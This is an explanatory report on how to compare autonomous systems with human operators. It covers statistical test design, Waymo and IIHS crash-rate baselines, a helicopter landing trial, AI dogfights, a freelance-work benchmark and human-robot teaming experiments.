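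Choosing the margin after seeing the results would defeat its purpose, as would treating the absence of a statistically significant difference as proof of parity. Smaller tests are less likely to detect a difference, so a programme could claim parity simply because it had done very little testing.

### How many missions?

Suppose a mission succeeds if the searcher reaches the old pass mark of 16 contacts. In the long run crews succeed on 90 percent of missions and so does the autonomous boat, although the navy doesn't know this yet. It sends each on 20 missions. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is

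√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.095

A 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, or about 16 percentage points. So if the boat and the crews each succeed on 18 of 20 missions, the boat's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points below the crews' to 16 points above it.

Passing the boat if it succeeds at least as often as the crews, without further statistical analysis, would often give the wrong result. If the boat and the crews each ran 20 missions, a boat exactly as good as the crews would fail this test 39 percent of the time by chance. A boat whose true success rate is only 80 percent would pass about 25 percent of the time.

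To find out how many missions it needs, the navy has to choose two error rates. The first is the chance of passing a boat that is 10 points worse, which is usually 5 percent. The second is the chance of failing a boat that really is as good as the crews. If the navy accepts 20 percent, the test has a power of 80 percent. The number of missions for each side is then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.10²

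where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5 percent and 20 percent. The answer is about 112 missions each. If both boats go out every working day, the comparison takes around five months.

Other pass marks need very different numbers of missions. These use the same two error rates:

| What the navy wants to show | True success rates | Missions needed |
|---|---|---|
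| Boat is at most 10 points worse | Both 90% | 112 each |
| Boat is at most 5 points worse | Both 90% | 446 each |
| Boat is at most 10 points worse | Boat 95%, crews 90% | 38 each |
| Boat is better | Boat 95%, crews 90% | 341 each |
| Boat succeeds on more than 80% | Boat 90% | 83, by the boat only |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of missions, because the formula divides by the margin squared. For a boat that succeeds 90 percent of the time, testing against a fixed level takes by far the fewest missions, since no crew has to sail. But a fixed pass mark set by measuring crews once, on 20 missions, would be uncertain, because 18 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent.

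The navy needs fewer missions if it sends the crew and the boat to the same layout in the same weather. Suppose that on 6 percent of days conditions are so bad that both fail, and each fails alone on another 4 percent. Only the days on which their results differ help show which is better, and chance affects the comparison less. About 50 missions each, run in pairs, would then be enough, instead of 112 each.

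Counting the contacts found on each mission also helps, because scoring missions only as successes or failures discards the difference between finding 16 contacts and finding 20. If the number found varies from mission to mission with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 28 missions each for the boat and the human operators would be enough to show that the boat finds at most one contact fewer on average. Testers should not treat every contact as a separate trial, because a foggy morning affects all the contacts on a mission. Twenty missions with 20 contacts each contain 400 contacts, but even a correlation of 0.1 between contacts on the same mission reduces these to the equivalent of about 138 independent contacts.

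The number of crews matters as much as the number of missions. If one crew sails all 112 missions, the navy learns very little about other crews. The 764 diagnoses in the 2025 study came from only 21 doctors, and the best was right twice as often as the average. With only three or four doctors, the baseline could easily have been 12 or 30 percent. This is less of a problem for the autonomous boat, because every copy runs the same software.

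### Failures that almost never happen

Some failures, such as running down a swimmer, are so serious that even one in a thousand missions is too many. A good boat will probably never do this during a test, so the navy has to work out how much evidence of safety a test without such a failure provides.

If the boat's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The navy can rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 20 clean missions, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean missions, or more than eight years at one a day.

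A boat whose true failure rate is one in 2,000 missions, half the rate allowed, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. After one failure, it needs about 4,700 missions in total to support the same claim. A boat that fails once in 10,000 missions has a 74 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so a programme that wants to pass on the first attempt needs a boat about ten times better than the requirement.

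Rare failures are even harder to compare between the boat and human crews. If both fail once in 1,000 missions, showing that the boat fails no more than twice as often as crews would take roughly 12,000 missions by each. No navy will run that test, but a navy could estimate the crews' failure rate from decades of accident records. Those records probably leave out near misses, and their mix of calm harbours and winter storms depends on what the crews happened to meet.

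Ten boats could sail the 3,000 missions in ten months, and simulation could supply far more if the simulated sea is realistic enough. Either way, the missions have to resemble the ones the boat will do in service, including those with swimmers nearby, and the software has to stay the same. If the developers release an update after mission 2,000, the navy has to restart the count or find some other reason to believe the update did not affect how the boat avoids people.

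## What have direct comparisons with human operators found?

Driving has by far the best comparisons with human operators, because driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles in the same cities where people do the same job. No navy could collect that much service data for its search boat. The comparisons from aviation and freelance work are much smaller, but they show more about judgment, which crash counts barely measure.

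### Driverless taxis and the average driver

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the most mileage of any company. On its safety page, it compares its cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas. The cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
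| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 180. For serious injuries and deaths, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it.

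Crashes per mile is an outcome measure that applies to driverless cars as easily as contacts found applies to uncrewed boats. The human rate is hard to work out, because people drive on different streets from Waymo's cars and often don't report their accidents, whereas Waymo's cars record every collision, however minor.

### How Waymo works out the human rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them.

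It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three, but if the taxis do three quarters of their driving downtown, they should be compared with a human rate of five (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2). Without this adjustment, the taxis would look worse than they are, because their passengers more often want to go to busy places.

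Waymo then adjusts the human injury crash rate for unreported accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two comparisons probably favour the human drivers slightly.

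The unit has to match as well. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own cars and miles, so the equivalent human figure is the number of crashed vehicles. Using the number of crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, because the average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles.

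Some differences remain. Crashes are more common late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. The share of crashes that people don't report may also vary by city, so a national estimate of 32 percent could be wrong for some cities.

### An independent comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It addresses the reporting problem by removing from the machines' total the incidents that a human driver wouldn't have reported, rather than adding unreported accidents to the human total. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the companies' descriptions of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on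 it. An incident in which a passenger complained of pain and then walked away did not usually count, but any airbag deployment did.

They began with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, they had 736 with usable descriptions. Only 159 of these, or 22 percent, passed or might have passed the reasonable-person test. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which covered about 50 million miles.

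Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. That is 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that rate was based on only two crashes.

The reasonable-person test is subjective, so the researchers checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68 percent of the crashes they had called reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 16 percent of the rest. These figures suggest that they sorted the incidents sensibly, and perhaps that they slightly overcounted the autonomous vehicles' reportable crashes.

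The Waymo and IIHS studies both found that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but their human baselines differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27, less than a fifth of that. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably geography, since Waymo gives most weight to the busy districts where its taxis drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The baselines also cover different years. Waymo's cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than the first baseline and, in the IIHS data, 76 percent fewer than the second. A system with a smaller advantage could easily have beaten Waymo's baseline but not the IIHS one.

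An earlier baseline for the same city was higher still. Hill (2023), in *Test and Measurement*, reported on a study by the University of Michigan, Virginia Tech, General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise. The study found that San Francisco's human ride-hail drivers had 64.9 crashes per million miles on roads with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour. That is 27 times the rate of 2.40 that Teoh and colleagues calculated from police reports. The ride-hail figure includes crashes of any severity, so it would suit a robotaxi company that counts every crash, however minor. Comparing it with only a robotaxi's police-reportable crashes would make the robotaxi look misleadingly safe.

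### Which crashes do the cars avoid?

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies a good deal by crash type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newer figures show the same pattern. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes of this type, while Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end collisions the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48 percent.

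Being hit from behind is harder to avoid because the other driver often causes the collision. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The 40 percent figure is uncertain enough to be compatible with no difference.

Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the types of crashes that automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers have. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19 to 56 percent of the human share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight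 times as often as they ran into another vehicle. This method can't show whether driverless vehicles crash more or less often overall, because a company's vehicles could have a smaller share of serious crash types and still crash more often per mile.

The companies write the descriptions of their own crashes, which Jang showed to be a weakness in the records. Jang used an AI model to sort the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way, because its output tended to follow the company's account. Jang therefore relied on the contact points for the rear-end analysis. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves, which is probably safer, but their figures on who hit whom also depend on what the companies wrote.

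Injury figures are hard to compare because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, whereas about half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, someone was injured in 66 percent of those with human drivers and 28 percent of those with driverless vehicles. Counting only driverless vehicles with passengers raises the second figure to 44 percent, so empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. This is a good answer, because if empty vehicles had a large effect, the injury reduction should be noticeably bigger than the airbag reduction.

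### Deaths and freeways

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one about every 45 million miles, so they would have had roughly one in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the expected number for human drivers is still only about six. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

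Simulation offers some indirect evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these were all crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so the method could not reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

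Freeways turned out to be the more urgent gap. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported in November that California regulators had called the cars an "imminent hazard" and ordered them off the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country. The human baselines exclude freeways, so neither the 82 percent nor the 68 percent figure was evidence about these roads. A regulator who knows that a car behaves dangerously around roadworks also has no reason to wait until its crash rate is worse than people's before acting.

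Even results from ordinary streets apply only to the vehicles studied. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said that the federal data system could not keep track of a large expansion.

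### The careful and competent driver

The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Suppose such people do 10 percent of all driving and crash five times as often per mile as attentive drivers. If attentive drivers have one crash over a given distance, the average is 1.4 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5). A driverless car with a crash rate 20 percent below the average would have 1.12 crashes over the same distance, 12 percent more than an attentive driver.

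Waymo compares its cars with the average driver because it wants to know how they change current road safety, and because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but warn that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Waymo's crash rate is low enough to compare well even with a fairly demanding baseline. On the IIHS figures, attentive drivers would need to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to do better than Waymo's cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites found that, over 25 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people in newer cars, which have better safety equipment.

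Some lawmakers have chosen the higher standard. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which many countries use to approve cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane, requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It defines "preventable" by modelling a competent and careful driver in certain situations. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, which is hard braking on a dry road.

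The model allows testers to calculate who could have stopped in time. Suppose a car at 60 kilometres per hour meets one that cuts in at 30, so the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second:

- Before the model driver brakes, 1.15 seconds pass and the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres.
- While the brakes build up to full force, it shrinks by another 4.5 metres.
- Full braking removes the remaining difference in speed over 2.4 metres.

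The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, an automated system must avoid hitting it. If it cuts in 10 metres ahead, the standard allows a collision because the model driver would also crash, even though a computer that reacts in a fifth of a second might have avoided it.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to set safety principles aimed at a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that covers more than reaction times. The phrase resembles the existing test for careless driving, which courts apply to a person's conduct on a particular occasion. Someone who runs a red light on an empty road has driven carelessly even though no crash occurred, and 20 years without an accident would not be a defence. On this approach, a company whose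 cars have an excellent average safety record could still have to answer for how they behave around roadworks.

### A helicopter that lacked a pilot's judgment

In aviation, the usual standard is a qualified pilot, and a University of Maryland study shows how hard it is to turn that standard into a test. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, used flight data from a UH-1 helicopter with software that chose where to land. The mission was to deliver supplies to Marines in places with no prepared landing pad, a job the Navy and Marine Corps give only to qualified helicopter commanders. A safety pilot sat at the controls on every flight.

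Before landing, those commanders work through a checklist of the site's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the engine power available. The software could assess all of these except elevation and power. Its contract required a clear circle ten metres in radius, with a further ten metres between the circle and the nearest obstacle. Together, the circle and this margin cover more than seven times the area the rotor sweeps. The slope had to be below three degrees, although the helicopter can land on a slope of six, and the software had to detect an 18-inch equipment case on the ground.

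Costello and colleagues treated six helicopter flights in Virginia, between December 2017 and January 2018, as a developmental test. The test team placed cases around the landing zones and drove a golf cart into the helicopter's path to see whether it would break off its approach. The helicopter needed 25 autonomous landings without a safety problem to pass, and it made 33.

They treated 15 more flights, during a Marine exercise in the California desert in the spring of 2018, as an operational test. The Marines now chose the landing zones, and the standard was whether the safety pilot agreed with the software's decisions. The helicopter made 46 autonomous landings, including one in a dust cloud that completely hid the ground from the pilot. But several times the pilot had to take over:

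- Marines had marked a landing spot on a dirt runway with sandbags, as they normally do. The software treated the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot.
- At a site where Marines needed water, the software could not find enough clear ground among the bushes. The pilot landed there by hand.
- The software treated any object 11 inches high as a hazard. A pilot would have known that the air from the rotor would blow a tumbleweed away.

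Costello and colleagues concluded that the system was neither effective nor suitable for the mission. They also showed the results to senior naval officers who qualify helicopter commanders, and all agreed that the system could not yet make a qualified pilot's decisions.

The software was too cautious, but none of its choices would have been unsafe. Its caution came largely from the wide safety margin required by the contract, which caused no problems on cleared ground in Virginia but ruled out usable sites in the desert. The developers had also built the software as a technology demonstration, not for service.

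"Judgment" also covers different failings here. Handling the tumbleweeds required knowing what a rotor does to loose plants, while handling the sandbags required knowing a convention, which a programmer could have added. In Virginia, the pilot once took over to land closer to some high-ranking officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. The software had no information about the officers, and a pilot would also have needed to be told they were there.

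According to the table of results, the pilot and the software disagreed on only two of the 15 desert flights. The same test pilot flew all 15, and no second pilot judged the same sites, so we don't know how often two qualified commanders would have disagreed. A committee of flight-test experts reviewed the data, which helps, but the baseline was still a commander's opinion rather than a measured human success rate.

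### Dogfights

Air combat is easier to score. In August 2020, at the end of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. This win came before the test flights in which pilots kept switching the software off.

The rules suited the software. Fights were at close range, with guns only. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021), by Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin, whose program came second among the AI entries, describes the scoring. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and did more damage at closer range. Neither side had to aim a real gun or conserve ammunition.

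The program also had perfect information about the other aircraft's position and movement, while the pilot had to follow his opponent through a virtual reality headset. A real fighter would have to get this information from radar and cameras, which can lose a target. Much of the program's success came from head-on shots, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. The pilot had spent years learning to avoid those shots, but a collision in the simulation would have put no one in danger. The 5–0 score is therefore good evidence that the software could aim and manoeuvre better than the pilot under these rules, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in combat.

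Later trials used real aircraft and produced fewer scores. In 2023, DARPA and the Air Force flew an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, against an F-16 with a human pilot, but did not announce who had won. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing had an AI program fly a Gripen E in simulated long-range combat, once against a real Gripen D. The companies said the program manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, but they did not publish a win rate.

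Uncrewed combat aircraft have since fired real missiles. In late 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma and Boeing's MQ-28 each destroyed a jet-powered target drone. These demonstrations showed that the aircraft and weapons worked together. They provide no human baseline because no human pilot attacked the same targets under the same conditions.

### Paid freelance work

For software agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, the closest equivalent is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025). It has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in areas such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported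 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This task is unusually realistic, and the comparison is demanding because the human work comes from professionals. The test scores only the finished product, so an agent gets no credit for an animation that is nearly right, just as a client would probably refuse to pay for it.

But the human level is below 100 percent. If a second, equally good freelancer did every project and the judges never saw a tie, the second would beat the first about half the time. Ties count as successes, so the actual figure would be higher, perhaps much higher for simple jobs. A score of 41.3 percent is therefore closer to a typical professional's than it looks, but measuring how close would require a second set of freelancers. The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do, such as asking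 what the client meant by "modern" and revising a draft after the client has seen it.

### What the comparisons share

In each comparison, somebody had to narrow the human job before a machine could take part in a test of it:

| Comparison | Who represented people | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Everyone driving in the same areas | Crashes per mile, without freeways | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes |
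| Helicopter landings | One test pilot's opinion, reviewed by experts | Choice of landing spot | Passed the controlled test, failed the field test |
| Simulated dogfights | One experienced fighter pilot | Damage with guns at close range | The software won 5–0 |
| Freelance projects | One professional for each project | Quality of the finished work | 41.3% at least as good |

The machines did best where success was easy to define and the designers could prepare for most of what would happen. This helps explain why the same kind of technology can perform better than people in a dogfight but move clumsily beside a pile of sandbags. The freelance projects fit this pattern less well. Nobody can write a formula for a good animation, yet the best score on these projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

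The comparisons also used different kinds of human standard. Only the dogfight pitted a person against a machine under the same rules. The taxis were compared with a statistical average of human drivers, including drunk ones, while the helicopter was judged by an expert who had never been scored on the same 46 landings. Under the expert's standard, the taxis might have failed years earlier for a few bad decisions at roadworks. The helicopter's 79 landings without a crash would have counted in its favour under the taxis' standard, even though the Marines would still not have received their water and 79 landings are far too few to show much about safety.

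## Who is being measured when people and machines share a mission?

A driverless taxi replaces its driver, but the search boat may well work alongside a human crew. Suppose the navy sends both to search the same square, and together they report 17 of the 20 contacts. That count is still a sound measure of the pair's outcome, but the navy can't tell from it how good either the boat or the crew is.

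One partner may have contributed much more than the other. Perhaps the autonomous boat found 16 of the contacts and the crew found one. Even that wouldn't prove that the crew was useless, because it may have spent the day keeping fishing boats out of the autonomous boat's way. Porter and colleagues point out that a point guard in basketball may score few points, and a fighter pilot's wingman may shoot down few aircraft, while making everyone else's success possible.

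A task that nobody did is just as ambiguous. If the boat passes a raft without reporting it, its classifier may have failed, or the boat may have left the raft to the crew because the crew was closer, which isn't necessarily a bad decision. To find out which happened, testers need either a system that records its reasons or a lot of analysis afterwards.

There is some evidence that one partner often accounts for most of a team's score. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) includes a case study of earlier human-machine teams, in which high scores typically came from the machine acting independently. The machine could not adapt to the strategies its human partners preferred.

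### Tool or teammate?

How hard it is to separate the partners depends on what kind of partner the machine is. Porter and colleagues call a machine a true teammate only if it meets three conditions:

- The partners influence each other's situation. If the boat searches the western strip, the crew has less left to search.
- They share a higher-level goal. Both are trying to find everyone in the water, beyond completing the tasks they were given.
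- They coordinate. The boat changes its decisions because of what the crew does. This doesn't require a joint plan or a conversation, as long as the boat takes the crew's actions into account.

Porter and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that serves as a fighter pilot's wingman. It keeps formation, attacks the targets that the pilot chooses and warns of threats. A human wingman does the same things to serve the pilot's larger goal, and would drop any of them if the situation required it. If the uncrewed aircraft only carries out its assigned tasks, they consider it a tool, and compare it to a tethered glider that carries extra weapons for the pilot. Choosing targets for it is one step beyond firing a missile that guides itself, and its warnings resemble those of an ordinary missile warning system.

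Testers can therefore judge this aircraft on its assigned tasks alone, because none of its decisions depends on what the pilot is trying to achieve. They can measure how well it holds formation, how often it hits the chosen target and how many threats it misses. They should still check whether it changes the pilot's behaviour, since any equipment can affect how people act, as an oddly shaped handle changes how they swing a hammer.

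If the aircraft were a true teammate, testers would have to cover every task in the mission, not only those assigned to it. They would also have to test how it chooses which tasks to pursue and how that choice changes with the pilot's decisions. This becomes harder as the navy or air force fixes less of the division of labour beforehand.

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three conditions. By its definition, a person and a machine that search separate sections of an area are not a team. A navy could therefore score the crew and the boat separately by giving the crew the eastern half of the square and the boat the western half, but neither would then catch what the other missed.

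In 2020, Porter and colleagues wrote that most autonomous systems were tools and that effective true teaming was a distant prospect. Researchers now study AI agents that must divide work with people in a shared workspace. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, which covers 1,482 sessions with simulated human collaborators, reports that adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating them.

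### Robots with and without an operator

The most direct way to find out what a person contributes to a mission is to run it again without that person's help. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports an Australian experiment that did this with search robots. The experiment was based on DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which teams of robots explored tunnels, underground urban areas and caves, and it used the robots from an entry that tied for the top score in the 2021 final. A team earned a point for each hidden object, or artifact, that it identified correctly and located to within five metres.

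Records of four hour-long runs in a cave showed that the operators had steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, which suggested that the robots might manage without them. To test this, the researchers built courses with tunnels, ramps, barrels and dead ends at a site in Brisbane, and ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days. Each mission had 16 artifacts, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin. Most missions used three robots: two tracked vehicles and a four-legged Spot.

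In six missions, the operator could redirect the robots or steer them remotely. In the other six, the operator launched them and then had to leave them alone. Two experts, each with about 100 earlier runs, took part. These are the artifacts found in each pair of missions:

| Course and operator | With intervention | Without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
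| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, or 84 percent, compared with 94 percent for the missions with intervention. The difference is probably two artifacts that an operator confirmed after the 30 minutes ran out.

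Intervention added almost two artifacts per mission on average, but seven of the 11 extra artifacts came from a single pair. The researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap, and the robots got stuck there until time ran out. In another mission on the same course, the robots found 14 artifacts without help. Intervention made no difference to the score in three of the six pairs. The operator mainly protected against an occasional bad mission rather than steadily adding points, and a navy that ran only the last pair would have concluded that it didn't need an operator.

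The other results also favoured intervention, some only slightly. The robots covered about 17,700 square metres with intervention and 15,900 without it, and found their first artifact after 2 minutes 24 seconds instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. Safety observers recorded two safety events with intervention and three without, which is too few to compare.

But operators who could intervene were slower to deal with what the robots found. On average, 1 minute 43 seconds passed before they looked at a detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they had to leave the robots alone. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. They also rated their workload higher. If the mannequin had been an injured person, the delay might have mattered more than finding an extra helmet.

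The interviews show that operators are not always good judges of their own contribution. After the last mission, one said, "I think the robots actually covered the course quicker than I did." That operator was right, as the robots had found all 16 artifacts four minutes sooner without intervention. After an earlier mission, the other operator believed that intervening would have scored two more points, but intervention on that course had just produced the same score. This operator also admitted to intervening more on a day when trouble with the robots had caused a bad mood. Both came to trust the robots more after watching them work alone, though they couldn't always understand the robots' choices. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators had taken control because they lacked confidence in the robots, and had rolled and damaged them.

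Even "without intervention," the operators had to confirm every artifact, because the robots' detectors had a low threshold and produced many false alarms. The designers had chosen that threshold knowing that a person would filter the reports. Testing the detectors alone would have produced a misleadingly poor score, since the designers would have set them differently for a mission with nobody to check the reports.

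The mission with intervention also always came first, so operators had already seen the course when they confirmed artifacts in the next one. This probably made them quicker and could explain part of the difference in reviewing times. With only two operators, both experts, the experiment can't show what an ordinary operator would add. Since no people searched the course without robots, it measures the value of intervention but not the value of the robots.

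### Twenty-one ways to cross a minefield

Robinson and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the work. Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University compared many more, but only in simulation. In their simulation, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads, some of them mined. A drone films the road ahead, and either a person or an AI program judges whether the road is clear. A mine delays the vehicle but doesn't destroy it.

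Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* reports results from an early version with a small map. The AI program needed one minute per road and a person needed 30. With AI alone, the vehicle took an average of 75.6 minutes and hit 0.26 mines per crossing. With people alone, it hit none but took 212 minutes, although one of the paper's charts gives 137. In a mixed arrangement, a person redid any judgment in which the program had too little confidence. The vehicle then took 101.8 minutes and, as with people alone, hit no mines.

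A wider comparison in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025), however, found that mixed arrangements did not fall between the human-only and AI-only cases. Making the map larger while keeping the same density of mines also caused large changes in how some arrangements performed relative to the others.

Their fullest account, in INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026), a magazine for systems engineers, covers 21 arrangements that combine seven ways of judging roads with three ways of choosing a detour. The simulation ran 5,000 times in each environment. The AI program was right 80 to 85 percent of the time on sand but only 55 to 75 percent on rocky ground, while the simulated person varied less. The simulated person also got tired, so each decision lowered the bottom of their accuracy range by 0.3 percentage points and the top by 0.2, up to a limit. After 40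 decisions, a range of 70 to 80 percent would have dropped to 58 to 72 percent.

In one set of simulations, the researchers then enlarged the map from 5 by 5 junctions to 15 by 15. On small maps, all the arrangements led to similar numbers of mine hits. On large maps, it became much less safe to have people work alone or to have a person approve the program's judgments. Dividing the roads between person and program by terrain remained fairly safe.

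In the other set, the whole map had one type of terrain. People working alone were now among the least affected, while dividing the roads by terrain lost its advantage because one partner had to judge every road. The arrangement with a human approver, which had done so well on the early map, was sensitive to both kinds of change. This is a problem for policies that treat human approval as a general safeguard.

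The people judging these roads were simulated, and they did worse on large maps because the researchers had programmed them to tire. The simulation therefore can't predict how quickly a navy's own supervisors would tire. Its more useful result is that performance changed when only the arrangement changed. *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, the abstract of Singh's dissertation, describes such simulations as a way to choose which arrangements to test with people.

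### Why solo scores don't predict the joint result

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the solo and joint scores can be. Suppose a crew alone reports 85 percent of contacts and the autonomous boat alone reports 80 percent:

- If both search the whole square and miss contacts independently, together they report 97 percent (1 − 0.15 × 0.20).
- If the crew misses only contacts that the boat also misses, they report 85 percent.
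- If they divide the square equally, but each leaves the same tenth of it to the other, they report about 74 percent (0.9 × 0.825).

With a pass mark of 80 percent, both partners pass alone, but the pair could pass easily or fail.

In experiments with real people, combining people with AI often gives disappointing results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two alone. The same team's larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found that combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but, where researchers had also tested the AI alone, fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better partner.

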